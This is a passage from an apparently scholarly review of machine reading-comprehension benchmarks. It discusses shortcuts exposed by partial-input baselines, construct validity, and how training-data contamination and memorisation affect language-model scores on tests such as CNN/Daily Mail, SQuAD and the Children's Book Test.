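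One likely reason is that the filter limited each rule separately. A network can combine rules, and the combination may work even if each rule alone does not. Suppose that 90 questions with three candidates each have survived the filter:

| Situation | Questions | Who is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The first person and the most frequent person are different | 60 | The first person in 30, the most frequent in 30 |
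| They are the same person | 30 | One of the other two candidates |

Each rule gets 30 of the 90 right, no better than guessing. But a network can learn to choose the first person when the rules disagree and to avoid that person when they agree. It gets 30 right when the rules disagree and about 15 when they agree, by guessing between the other two people, for a total of about 45 out of 90, or 50%.

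The numbers are invented, but the filter pushes the data in this direction. Deleting a question that two rules solve lowers the accuracy of both, so these are the most efficient questions to delete. After filtering, a person who is mentioned both first and most often in the passage is less often the answer, and the network can learn this.

Kaushik and Lipton suspect another cause. Who-did-What keeps the real names, so the networks may memorise facts about particular people. A network might learn that presidents are often the answer. The filter made it useless to choose the most common surname, but it couldn't remove every pattern in who appears in the first sentence of a news report. Kaushik and Lipton took the result as support for replacing names with codes, as the CNN dataset does, but they didn't test this by retraining the passage-only network with codes.

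Real names also help a system that has only the question. In an example from Dhingra and colleagues, President-elect Barack Obama says he was unaware of alleged corruption by someone "arrested on charges of trying to sell Obama's senate seat". Anyone who remembers the news from December 2008 can answer Rod Blagojevich. The question-only network scored 41.8%, and 50.0% when trained on a larger set that Onishi and colleagues had filtered less strictly.

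The candidate list also reveals something about the question, because Onishi and colleagues left out anyone the question names. For the article about Pinochet, the list omits Frei, which shows that the question mentions him. A person could use this to guess that the question is about the Chilean presidency. The Gated-Attention Reader probably can't, because it uses the list only after it has distributed its attention, but the list still prevents it from choosing Frei as the answer.

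### Artificial stories and free choice of words

The bAbI tasks are 20 sets of questions that a program generates from templates, with a vocabulary of only about 150 words. Their passages describe simple actions in a simulated world. Kaushik and Lipton report that passage-only networks scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On task 18, a question-only network scored 91%, against 93% for the full network, which had both the passage and the question. Some of the full networks had also learned poorly. On task 3, the network scored 60% with random questions but only 39% with the right ones.

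On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of words from the passage, a network that gave exactly the right answer to 70.7% of the questions got 10.9% right without the question and 0.6% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton attribute the low scores to the careful design of the dataset. The format also keeps scores low, since a system that can't see the question has thousands of possible answers to choose from instead of three or four. On F1, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the passage-only network scored 14.8%, below the 20% that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had reported for a simple baseline in *SQuAD*.

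### Choosing an ending without the story

Tests that remove part of the input can also expose clues in the answer options. In the Story Cloze Test, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. One story is about John, who acts silly to attract a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

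The same person wrote both endings for each story in the test, so that differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer. Both endings also had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Nine baselines scored roughly at chance (50%).

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues chose the right ending to a story 72.4% of the time with a simple classifier that ignored the story itself, as they reported in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017). The best previous system scored 2.3 points more. The classifier used the length of the ending, sequences of up to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, Schwartz and colleagues replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their grammatical labels so that these would capture style rather than subject matter.

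According to *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017), the roughly 100,000 training stories have no wrong endings, so the classifier learned from the 1,871 stories in the development set. It first judged each ending separately, with 64.5% accuracy. If it gave both endings of a story the same label, it reversed the label it was less sure of, which raised the score to 72.4%.

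The result is reliable. The test set has 1,871 stories, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, and another team's system that used only the endings scored 72.5% at around the same time. If the classifier used clues where they were available and chose at random elsewhere, about 45% of the stories had useful clues.

The clues came from the instructions, because people write differently when asked to make an ending wrong. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter than their right ones (8.47 words on average against 8.75), had fewer pronouns, and used more negative words such as "hates". Having the same person write both endings could not prevent this, because the differences came from the task rather than the writer.

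Schwartz and colleagues then added a language model that used the story. The language model alone scored 67.7%, and the combination reached 75.2%, a new best result. A system that did not use the first four sentences was therefore less than three points below that result.

### What can such a test prove?

A high score without the passage proves that some clue in the rest of the item is enough to answer some of the questions, but a system that has the passage may not rely on that clue. It has learned from different material and may have found better evidence.

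Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if half of each example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when shown the whole example.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 70% when it saw only the second sentence and 91% when it saw both. Srikanth and Rudinger then took items whose second sentence was likely to contain clues to the answer, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one item, the second sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original first sentence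 contradicts this by having the girl walk the ox in a green field. In the rewritten first sentence, the ox carries her through the Sahara.

A system that relied only on the second sentence would give the same answer as before and be wrong. RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten SNLI items right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the correct answer changed from "neither" to "implies". Each kind had only 50 items, but the overall results show fairly clearly that RoBERTa usually used the first sentence.

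Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by swapping in text from another item at random. On a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, a system given an unrelated passage should say that there is no answer. The systems they tested switched to that response about 98% to 99% of the time. On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, some changed their answer less than 70% of the time. Whether a system exploits a clue therefore depends on the dataset. Neither study included the Children's Book Test, CNN or Who-did-What.

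Even a perfect score on the swapping test would not rule out word matching. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a system would do very well by looking for shared words, because a random passage has few words in common with the question.

A dataset can be flawed even when systems score low on half the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial dataset in which each sentence of a pair contains a code word, and only the two code words together reveal the answer. A system that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, but a system that sees both can use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

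They found a similar clue in SNLI. A system that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. In one item, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The system correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

Word matching is another shortcut that input-removal tests miss, because it needs both the question and the passage. MCTest would have done well on such a test, because BERT scored only 38.7% when trained without the stories, little more than always choosing the longest option would score. Yet the word-matching program from 2013 answered about 60% of the MC500 questions correctly.

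The same applies to Kaushik and Lipton's verdict that CNN "appears to be the most carefully designed" of the cloze datasets they tested. The most useful feature in Chen and colleagues' classifier was whether the words next to a name in the article matched the words next to the gap in the question. Neither the question-only nor the passage-only network could have used this feature.

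## Does a high score on such a test show understanding?

Shortcuts make a high score weaker evidence of understanding, but how much weaker depends on what "understanding" means. Soon after helping to create MCTest, Burges proposed a definition in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text* (2013). By this definition, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer, and those speakers agree that its reply answers the question and contains nothing irrelevant.

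This definition concerns only the answers. The machine doesn't have to work like a human mind or represent meaning in any particular way.

### The case for testing with questions

Burges preferred testing machines with questions to using the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Following the computer scientist Hector Levesque, he objected that the Turing test had led researchers to work on fooling people. He added that a user might be happy to discover she was talking to a machine if it was plainly cleverer than any person.

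Another reason Richardson and colleagues used a reading test was that very different systems can take it, since a system only has to give an answer. Semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal statements, also aims at comprehension, but scoring it requires everyone to use the same notation for meaning, and nobody knew which notation suited unrestricted text.

Burges's definition of comprehension covers any question about a text that most people could answer, but MCTest has only four questions per story, all multiple-choice. A high score is good evidence of comprehension in his sense only if those four questions are a fair sample and choosing an answer is about as hard as producing one.

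Burges suggested ways to make the test harder if it proved too easy, such as allowing several correct options or none. He also described how a system that answers many questions well can fail absurdly on another. AskMSR, which combined hand-written patterns with web searches, could answer complex questions, but when asked how many feet there are in a "lightyear", it returned "Winnie the Pooh", which it had connected to the question through the Disney character Buzz Lightyear.

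### What should a reader know after reading a story?

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test designers concentrate on making questions difficult and neglect what the questions are about. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard at the gym. MCTest's rule that some questions should require information from several sentences is an example, because it controls difficulty but not which parts of the story the questions cover.

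They also object that CNN/Daily Mail covers only explicit statements about names, which they don't consider a principled choice of content. This is slightly unfair, since journalists wrote the bullet points to pick out what mattered in each article. But the questions ask only for a missing name, so they don't test most of what a reader learns about how and why something happened.

People who write questions tend to skip what seems obvious. In the story about Mara's umbrella, few would ask whether she had it with her when Okoye rang. A program that gets this wrong has missed the point of the call, but an ordinary test might never reveal the mistake.

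Dunietz and colleagues propose starting with a list of what a reader should know. For stories, they list four kinds of information, based on psychological research into what people attend to as they read:

- where people and things are
- what happens, and in what order
- what causes each event
- why the characters act as they do

In their example, a dog called Rover runs outside, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. To explain why he went in rather than staying out, a reader needs to know that rain falls on things outside, that going in will keep him dry, and that most dogs would rather be dry. The story states none of this. They mean even the full list as a minimum, since it leaves out the story's message and most questions about quantities.

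They tried the idea on two stories from RACE, the collection of English exams. They wrote 201 questions, asking for nearly every piece of information in two different ways, and gave them to XLNet, a language model similar to BERT that had scored 81.75% on RACE's own questions.

| | XLNet | Two people, on average | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| All wordings of a question correct | 20% | 93% | 4% |

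If XLNet's answers to two wordings had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). It got both right 20% of the time, which is not much better, so many of its correct answers probably didn't come from a consistent understanding of the story.

The experiment shows that a high score on RACE did not carry over to a more systematic set of questions about the same kind of text, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Dunietz and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong options with words found near the question's words in the story, so XLNet's errors may have come from this overlap rather than from difficulty with the content. They also tested only one model on two stories.

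Their approach is less neutral than Richardson and colleagues wanted, because somebody has to decide what understanding a story involves. But every test selects some content, whether the selection is made by writers, as in MCTest, or by a program that deletes words, as in the cloze datasets. With an explicit list, others can at least see what is missing.

### Words, statements and situations

Psychologists have a more general account of what readers construct from a text. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, apply it to tests for machines. In the account they use, the construction–integration model, a reader forms three kinds of representation:

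- the surface structure, which consists of the words and grammar
- the textbase, a set of statements with local links between them
- the situation model, a coherent picture of what is going on, which also draws on the reader's knowledge

They illustrate this with an MCTest story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and wanders into a forest. A reader can say who climbed out from the words of one sentence. To say where the princess wandered after escaping, the reader should connect "she" with the princess and recognise the climb as an escape, but a program might find the forest just by looking for a place. Saying what would have happened if the mother had been awake requires a model of the situation, because the reader has to change one part of it and work out the consequences.

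Sugawara and colleagues think that most reading datasets hardly test the situation model. The analysis of 100 CNN questions supports this for that dataset, since nearly all the answerable ones needed only a single sentence of the article. Sugawara and colleagues use the three levels as a guide to what a test should cover, and do not insist that machines read the way people do.

### Construct validity

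*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that a construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension. Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about that ability or trait. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, when personality tests raised the same problem of inferring a hidden trait from a score.

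*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the linguist David Schlangen's related distinction between what a benchmark claims to measure and what its dataset tests. Hermann and colleagues claimed to measure reading comprehension, but their dataset tests whether a system can restore a missing name to a bullet point. Construct validity concerns how well the tested task stands in for the claimed ability.

Sugawara and colleagues take six aspects of construct validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick. For a reading test, these lead to roughly the following questions:

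| Aspect | Question about the test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the range of reading skills? |
| Substantive | Do they check the process that leads to an answer? |
| Structural | Does the scoring reflect the different parts of the skill? |
| Generalisability | Are the answers reliable, and do the findings hold for other data? |
| External | Do the scores relate to other tests as one would expect? |
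| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores in practice? |

They consider the substantive aspect the most important, and shortcuts undermine it most. A single accuracy figure is also weak on the structural aspect, because two systems that both score 70% may fail on different kinds of question.

Removing every shortcut would not completely solve the problem, because there is no sharp line between a shortcut and knowledge. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how widely a pattern holds. A tendency for the most frequent name to be the answer in one dataset is a quirk, but it is common sense that drivers often find things left on their buses, and a good reader uses it. A test of reading alone therefore needs stories in which the usual guess is wrong. One way to make them is to change a few details of a passage and ask the same question again.

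### Three ways of asking

The formats of the early benchmarks have different strengths:

| Format | What it can ask | Shortcut it invites | Cost | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MCTest) | Almost anything, including reasons, totals and things that didn't happen | Choosing the option whose words best match the story | About $1 a question in 2013 | It covers the widest range of understanding and is easy to mark | The right answer is always in view |
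| Cloze from summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Which name belongs in a statement about the text | Finding a sentence with similar wording, or choosing a frequent name | Very little, if summaries already exist | Summaries often reword the main points, and there are enough to train a neural network | Nobody checks that each question has one clear answer |
| Cloze from running text (Children's Book Test) | Which word the author used next | Relying on grammar and the words beside the gap | Very little | It works with any book and can show whether a system uses the wider context | The story may not determine the missing word |

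Dunietz and colleagues don't regard multiple choice as adequate in the long run, because questions in ordinary life rarely come with a list of answers, and choosing from a list is easier than answering freely. They accept that a thorough multiple-choice test is useful in the meantime, because free answers are hard to mark. A program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer can reward a bad answer and penalise a good one, and human judges are expensive and don't always agree.

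The same objection applies to both cloze datasets, since systems tested on them also choose from candidate answers. Multiple choice therefore has the best claim of the three to test comprehension broadly, as long as the questions are carefully written.

People can write hard questions about simple stories. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues paid writers to produce new multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including MCTest and Project Gutenberg. The source and length of a passage had no significant effect on difficulty, which they measured as the gap between human and machine accuracy. On questions with clear answers, the gap was widest for the MCTest stories, at 21 points.

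Some of the strongest supporters of cloze questions made from summaries later came to doubt them. Four of the researchers behind CNN/Daily Mail also worked on NarrativeQA, a later set of questions about whole books and film scripts. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) wrote that most questions in existing datasets could be answered using superficial information, such as similar wording or how often a term occurs.

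### Does a system use every shortcut it could?

Experiments that removed the passage or the question did not show which shortcuts a system uses when it has both. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) tested how much one shortcut could explain on Quoref, a dataset whose questions should require coreference.

They wrote a program that finds the sentence most like the question and picks a name of the right type from it, such as a person for a "who" question. Its best version scored 21.5% on F1, the measure that gives partial credit. The smallest BERT model they tested scored about 51%, and the large version of RoBERTa scored 82%. This shortcut therefore can't account for most of the models' success. But the models may have relied on better shortcuts or combined several, so the result doesn't show that they had resolved the references.

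### When networks learn shortcuts

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how the mixture of training questions affects what a network learns. They adapted SQuAD to give each question an easy version with a shortcut and a hard version that required recognising a paraphrase.

One question is when Martin Luther graduated. In the hard version of the passage, he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a system has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The easy version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so a system can answer by picking the only date.

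BERT learned faster with easy questions of this kind, reaching 90% F1 after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for hard ones. It also needed only 96 of the units in its last layer to reach 91% with easy questions, compared with 384 for hard ones.

Lai and colleagues then trained networks on mixtures of easy and hard questions. The network that Seo and colleagues had designed for SQuAD scored 69% on the hard questions when trained only on hard ones, but 55% when 90% of its training questions were easy. Networks trained mostly on hard questions still did well on the easy ones.

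Their explanation is that training favours whatever reduces errors fastest. Once a network has learned a shortcut that answers nine questions in ten correctly, the few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning anything harder.

That explanation is plausible, but part of the 14-point drop may have come from a shortage of hard training questions. The total number of training questions stayed the same, so the mixture with 90% easy questions contained only about 630 hard ones, compared with 6,306 in the set without shortcuts. Either way, a large dataset can teach a difficult skill poorly if most of its questions don't require it. This is a concern for the CNN questions, because the word-distance method could answer half of them.

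### Right answers for the right reasons

Ray Choudhury and colleagues propose three conditions for saying that a system does a task as competently as a person. It must give correct answers, rely mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and keep doing so on new material that such a person could handle. An ordinary test score is evidence only for the first condition.

To check the others, they changed questions or passages so that the right answer changed too. One question asks whether *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) came out earlier. Replacing "earlier" with "later" reverses the answer, so a system that ignores the word will get one version wrong. For coreference, they added a sentence to the passage to make a different person the answer.

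| Test of RoBERTa, large version | F1 before the change | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, familiar words | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Comparison, words not used in training | 99.4% | 77.2% |
| Coreference | 92.0% | 70.7% |

RoBERTa's answers clearly depended on words such as "earlier" and "later", but its score fell by more than 20 points when the new word had not appeared in the training questions. A person who can say who is younger can also say who is "more junior". Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the models had learned particular wordings rather than a general idea of comparison.

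That verdict is a little harsh, since a score of 77.2% suggests that much of the skill did transfer. The coreference result is more damaging. It comes from only 100 altered questions, but a 21-point fall is too large to be due to chance. The large version of BERT fell even further, from 86.2% to 50.8%.

They also used two standard methods to estimate how much each word affected a model's answer. Larger models generally relied more on the words that should matter according to one method, but less according to the other. Changing the text and checking the answer was therefore more informative than trying to infer the reasons from the model's internal calculations.

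### People use partial clues too

Criticising a machine for using clues may seem unfair, since people use them too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that people often skim to save effort and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. A reader who guesses that a rapper is the "hip-hop star" in an article is reading sensibly. Understanding also comes in degrees, as teachers recognise when they say a pupil has partly understood something.

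This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a system must never use a clue, but a weaker defence of the scores. When a person does well on a reading test, an examiner can assume a good deal about what else that person can do, because people who skim can usually slow down and read properly. Dunietz and colleagues note that a machine's score does not justify the same assumptions. It matters whether the system still gets the answer when the clue is missing or misleading, and only a test that includes such cases can show this.

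### When a low score is the test's fault

A low score doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because the answer key may be wrong or the question may have several good answers. Disputed questions can be common even when trained writers earn $2 or more for each one, as in the 2022 study of seven passage sources. Two other people answered each of the study's 4,340 questions. Both agreed with the writer on 65.7% of them, and neither did on almost 10%.

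People scored 87.4% and eight models averaged 74.6% on the questions where at least one of the two agreed with the writer. Where both agreed, people scored 93.1% and the models averaged 78.2%. Disputed questions therefore lowered both human and machine scores, although some may have been difficult rather than faulty.

The human score used for comparison can also be misleading. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD at 90.5% F1, but *NewsQA* reported 80.7% for the same dataset, using a different method. A system that scored 85% would have outperformed people only by the second measure.

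A model can also score low because it writes a correct answer in the wrong form. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of language models with those in an earlier study. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.25 on four tests that require a free answer to match the key exactly, and 0.74 on ten other tests. They attribute the difference to formatting, since the earlier study had shown the models examples of how to answer and theirs had not.

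### Recent reviews of benchmarks

Later benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) used 29 experts to review papers on 445 language model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures involve some judgement, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

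*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from such findings that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". A test can be valid even if its creators never showed that it was. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for its purpose, despite several omissions.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same ability ranked the models similarly. If comprehension is a distinct ability, the rankings from two comprehension tests should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of reasoning or knowledge. They generally did not find this pattern. Except for summarisation, tests of different abilities often ranked the models as similarly as tests of the same ability did.

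This could mean that the comprehension tests don't measure comprehension specifically, or that models that are good at comprehension tend to be good at everything else. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such a general ability. The same doubt applies to CNN and SQuAD, which rank 20 systems in a very similar order. This agreement shows that the two tests have something in common, but not that it is comprehension.

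How a test is scored also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests marked by another language model differed most clearly from the rest. Multiple-choice tests and free answers marked by exact matching were harder to tell apart.

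## Can these tests still measure today's language models?

The networks of 2015 and 2016 learned mostly from the training questions supplied with each dataset. Current language models are trained on a large part of the web, which may include the tests' passages, questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it used the passage.

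### GPT-2 and *The Jungle Book*

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in about 8 million web pages, then gave it the Children's Book Test without training it on any of the questions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares the results with human scores of 92% on names and 96% on common nouns.

| | Names | Common nouns |
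|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 83.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 88.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| People, as measured in 2015 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Human score in OpenAI's announcement | 92% | 96% |

Even the smallest version beat the 2015 human scores. The largest scored about three points below the higher human scores, which apparently combine the correct answers of people and a machine.

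All the GPT-2 scores are for the validation books. Radford and colleagues didn't use the test set because they had found one of its five books, Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, in the training data. The 2015 human scores, however, come from the test books, which seem to be harder. The best earlier system, apparently Bajgar and colleagues' five combined readers, scored only 78.4% on names in the test books.

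Radford and colleagues checked for overlap by searching the training data for eight-word sequences from each test, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found no significant overlap with the validation books. On LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, also checked CoQA, a set of conversational questions about several kinds of passages, for overlap with the model's training data. About 15% of CoQA's news articles were in that data, and GPT-2's F1 score was about 3 points higher on those. The questions were not, because CoQA came out after OpenAI had finished collecting the pages. Training on the articles alone therefore seems to have helped a little.

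### Why are old books and news so exposed?

Anyone may copy a Project Gutenberg book, and many websites do. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) searched the web for ten-word sequences from novels. Google returned an average of 2,590 results for a sequence from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 279 for one from *Anne of Green Gables*. Removing one copy of such a book from the training data would probably leave others.

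Choosing obscure books keeps a test out of training data only temporarily. LAMBADA's passages come from unpublished novels in the BookCorpus collection, which OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate that 57% of the LAMBADA test passages were in GPT-3's training data. Only about 0.5% overlapped significantly with the training data of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

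The CNN and Daily Mail tests have an additional problem because the websites printed the articles beside the bullet points that were later turned into questions. A model trained on one of these pages has read both the passage and the original bullet point, including the name removed to make the question. The test replaces names with codes, which makes this harder to exploit, but a model may still recognise the story.

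MCTest was safer at first because its writers invented the stories for the test. Copies have since appeared online, and researchers use its training questions to teach models to answer questions, as Khashabi and colleagues did. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists both as ways that models can be exposed to test material, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss test questions, and developers deliberately training on a test to raise their scores. It adds that searches for matching word sequences miss paraphrases.

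The Children's Book Test has become training text. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more words than a child might encounter. For its first round, in 2023, the organisers supplied a corpus of 98 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), 5.55 million of those words, about 6%, came from the Children's Book Test. Anyone giving the test to one of these models should first check which of the test's books the model was trained on.

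The next year's corpus no longer lists the Children's Book Test. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement made from 1,000 of the most common children's books on Project Gutenberg. These may well include some of the test's 108 books.

### The name-cloze test

Chang and colleagues used a cloze test to find out which books a model has memorized. One example in their instructions to the model is "The door opened, and ___, dressed and hatted, entered with a cup of tea." The answer is Gerty, but nothing in the sentence identifies her.

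The researchers took 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020 and drew 100 passages from each. Each passage was 40 to 60 words long, counting punctuation marks as words, and contained one character's name and no other names. They removed the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required it to guess the name. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, scored 0.6%.

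| Books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 54% | 10% |
| *The Secret Garden* | 49% | 24% |
| 91 novels published before 1923, average | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| 101 novels by Black authors, average | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The models must have memorized a great deal of some books to score this far above 0.6%. A low score is harder to interpret, since a model may have been trained on a book without memorizing the names in a particular passage. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both, because popular books are also quoted in reviews, study guides and other books.

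The questions about names in the Children's Book Test resemble the name-cloze test, but Hill and colleagues meant them to measure how well a model uses context. Each question comes with twenty sentences of story and ten candidates, so a reader who has never heard of Mr. Baxter can still work out that he is the answer. The name-cloze test removes these aids. If a model can restore a name without them, it may also be answering the Children's Book Test question correctly without using the twenty sentences.

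Chang and colleagues also tested whether memorizing a book helped with other tasks. GPT-4's estimates of when a book was first published were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for those it had memorized least. For estimates of how much time passes in a scene, the advantage of familiar books was not statistically significant, and it disappeared in a larger sample. Memorization seems to help most when the answer is a fact the model could have stored, such as a missing name.

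More recent models show the same unevenness. *OWL* (2025) tested them with name-cloze questions in several languages and found high accuracy on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but almost none on less well-known books.

### How much does familiarity raise a reading score?

The small effects Radford and colleagues found may understate the problem for other models, since GPT-2 had not learned its training text very thoroughly. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, found a much stronger relationship. They took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from six datasets and used Wikipedia's edit history to find other versions of each paragraph that still contained the answer. They tested eight models whose training data is public and measured how closely each version resembled the model's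 training text.

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.1% on the most familiar versions and 12.5% on the least familiar. People's accuracy did not fall consistently as the versions became less familiar.

A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is well below the 50% or so expected from guessing, probably because Wu and colleagues had removed every question the model could answer correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its original answer would therefore score 0%. The result suggests that the model relied more on its original answer when the text was unfamiliar.

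This evidence is limited because heavily edited paragraphs may differ from the others in ways besides familiarity, and because none of the eight models had more than 13 billion parameters. But *MRCEval* (2025) also found that models of different sizes tended to make the same mistakes when a passage contradicted what they had learned.

One possible remedy is to change the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removes clues to the identity of people and things from the pretraining text, much as Hermann and colleagues removed names from the CNN articles. The resulting models made better use of evidence supplied with a question. At 1.7 billion parameters, they scored up to 10.4 points higher on a test of detecting statements that the evidence doesn't support.

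However, memory can't explain all of the success of current models, because even modest ones can answer straightforward questions about news stories they have never seen. *OKBench* (2025) automatically generates multiple-choice questions from news articles too recent to have been in the models' training data. People got only 10% right before reading the article. With the article, models above roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters came close to a perfect score.

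Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, directly measured the effect of training a model on the test itself, although not on a reading test. They compared accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases, using four benchmarks that cover school science, mathematics, everyday situations and academic subjects. The advantage of the original wording was 18.7 points greater for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions than for the clean model they started from.

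Among 47 publicly released models, contamination hardly affected the rankings. The correlation between rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng concluded that most contamination raises all models' scores by a similar amount.

That is reassuring for comparing many models with very different abilities, but less helpful for comparing the top few. The method could reliably detect only advantages of at least 3.4 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark. RoBERTa had already reached 95.3% on MC500 in 2019, so the ranking of two leading models could depend on a difference too small for the method to detect.

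### Guessing the missing question

Current models can often answer multiple-choice questions without being shown the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three tests of knowledge. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, most with four options.

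Balepur and colleagues then studied the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of it was superficial. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another question was about which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

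In other cases, the model tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, its reconstruction matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that this is less of a flaw, because it still requires scientific knowledge. They could not rule out that the model had memorized the question, although no reconstruction matched the original word for word.

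*BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction in a tool for checking tests. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question is equivalent to the original. Models that choose "soda can" over Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine may have worked out that the question is about recycling, or they may have picked the only drink.

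Training a model on the answer options alone, much as Si and colleagues did with MCTest, can reveal stronger clues than asking an existing model to guess. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), this method scored 87% on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a description. It also scored 51% on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, without the question or its image.

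Reconstructing the question from the answer options should help a model less on a test like MCTest. Given the options "at a café", "at the depot", "at Mara's house" and "in a shop", a model might guess that the question is about where something was found. It would still need the story to know that Okoye found the umbrella at the depot, but if the story was in its training data, it could recall this from memory.

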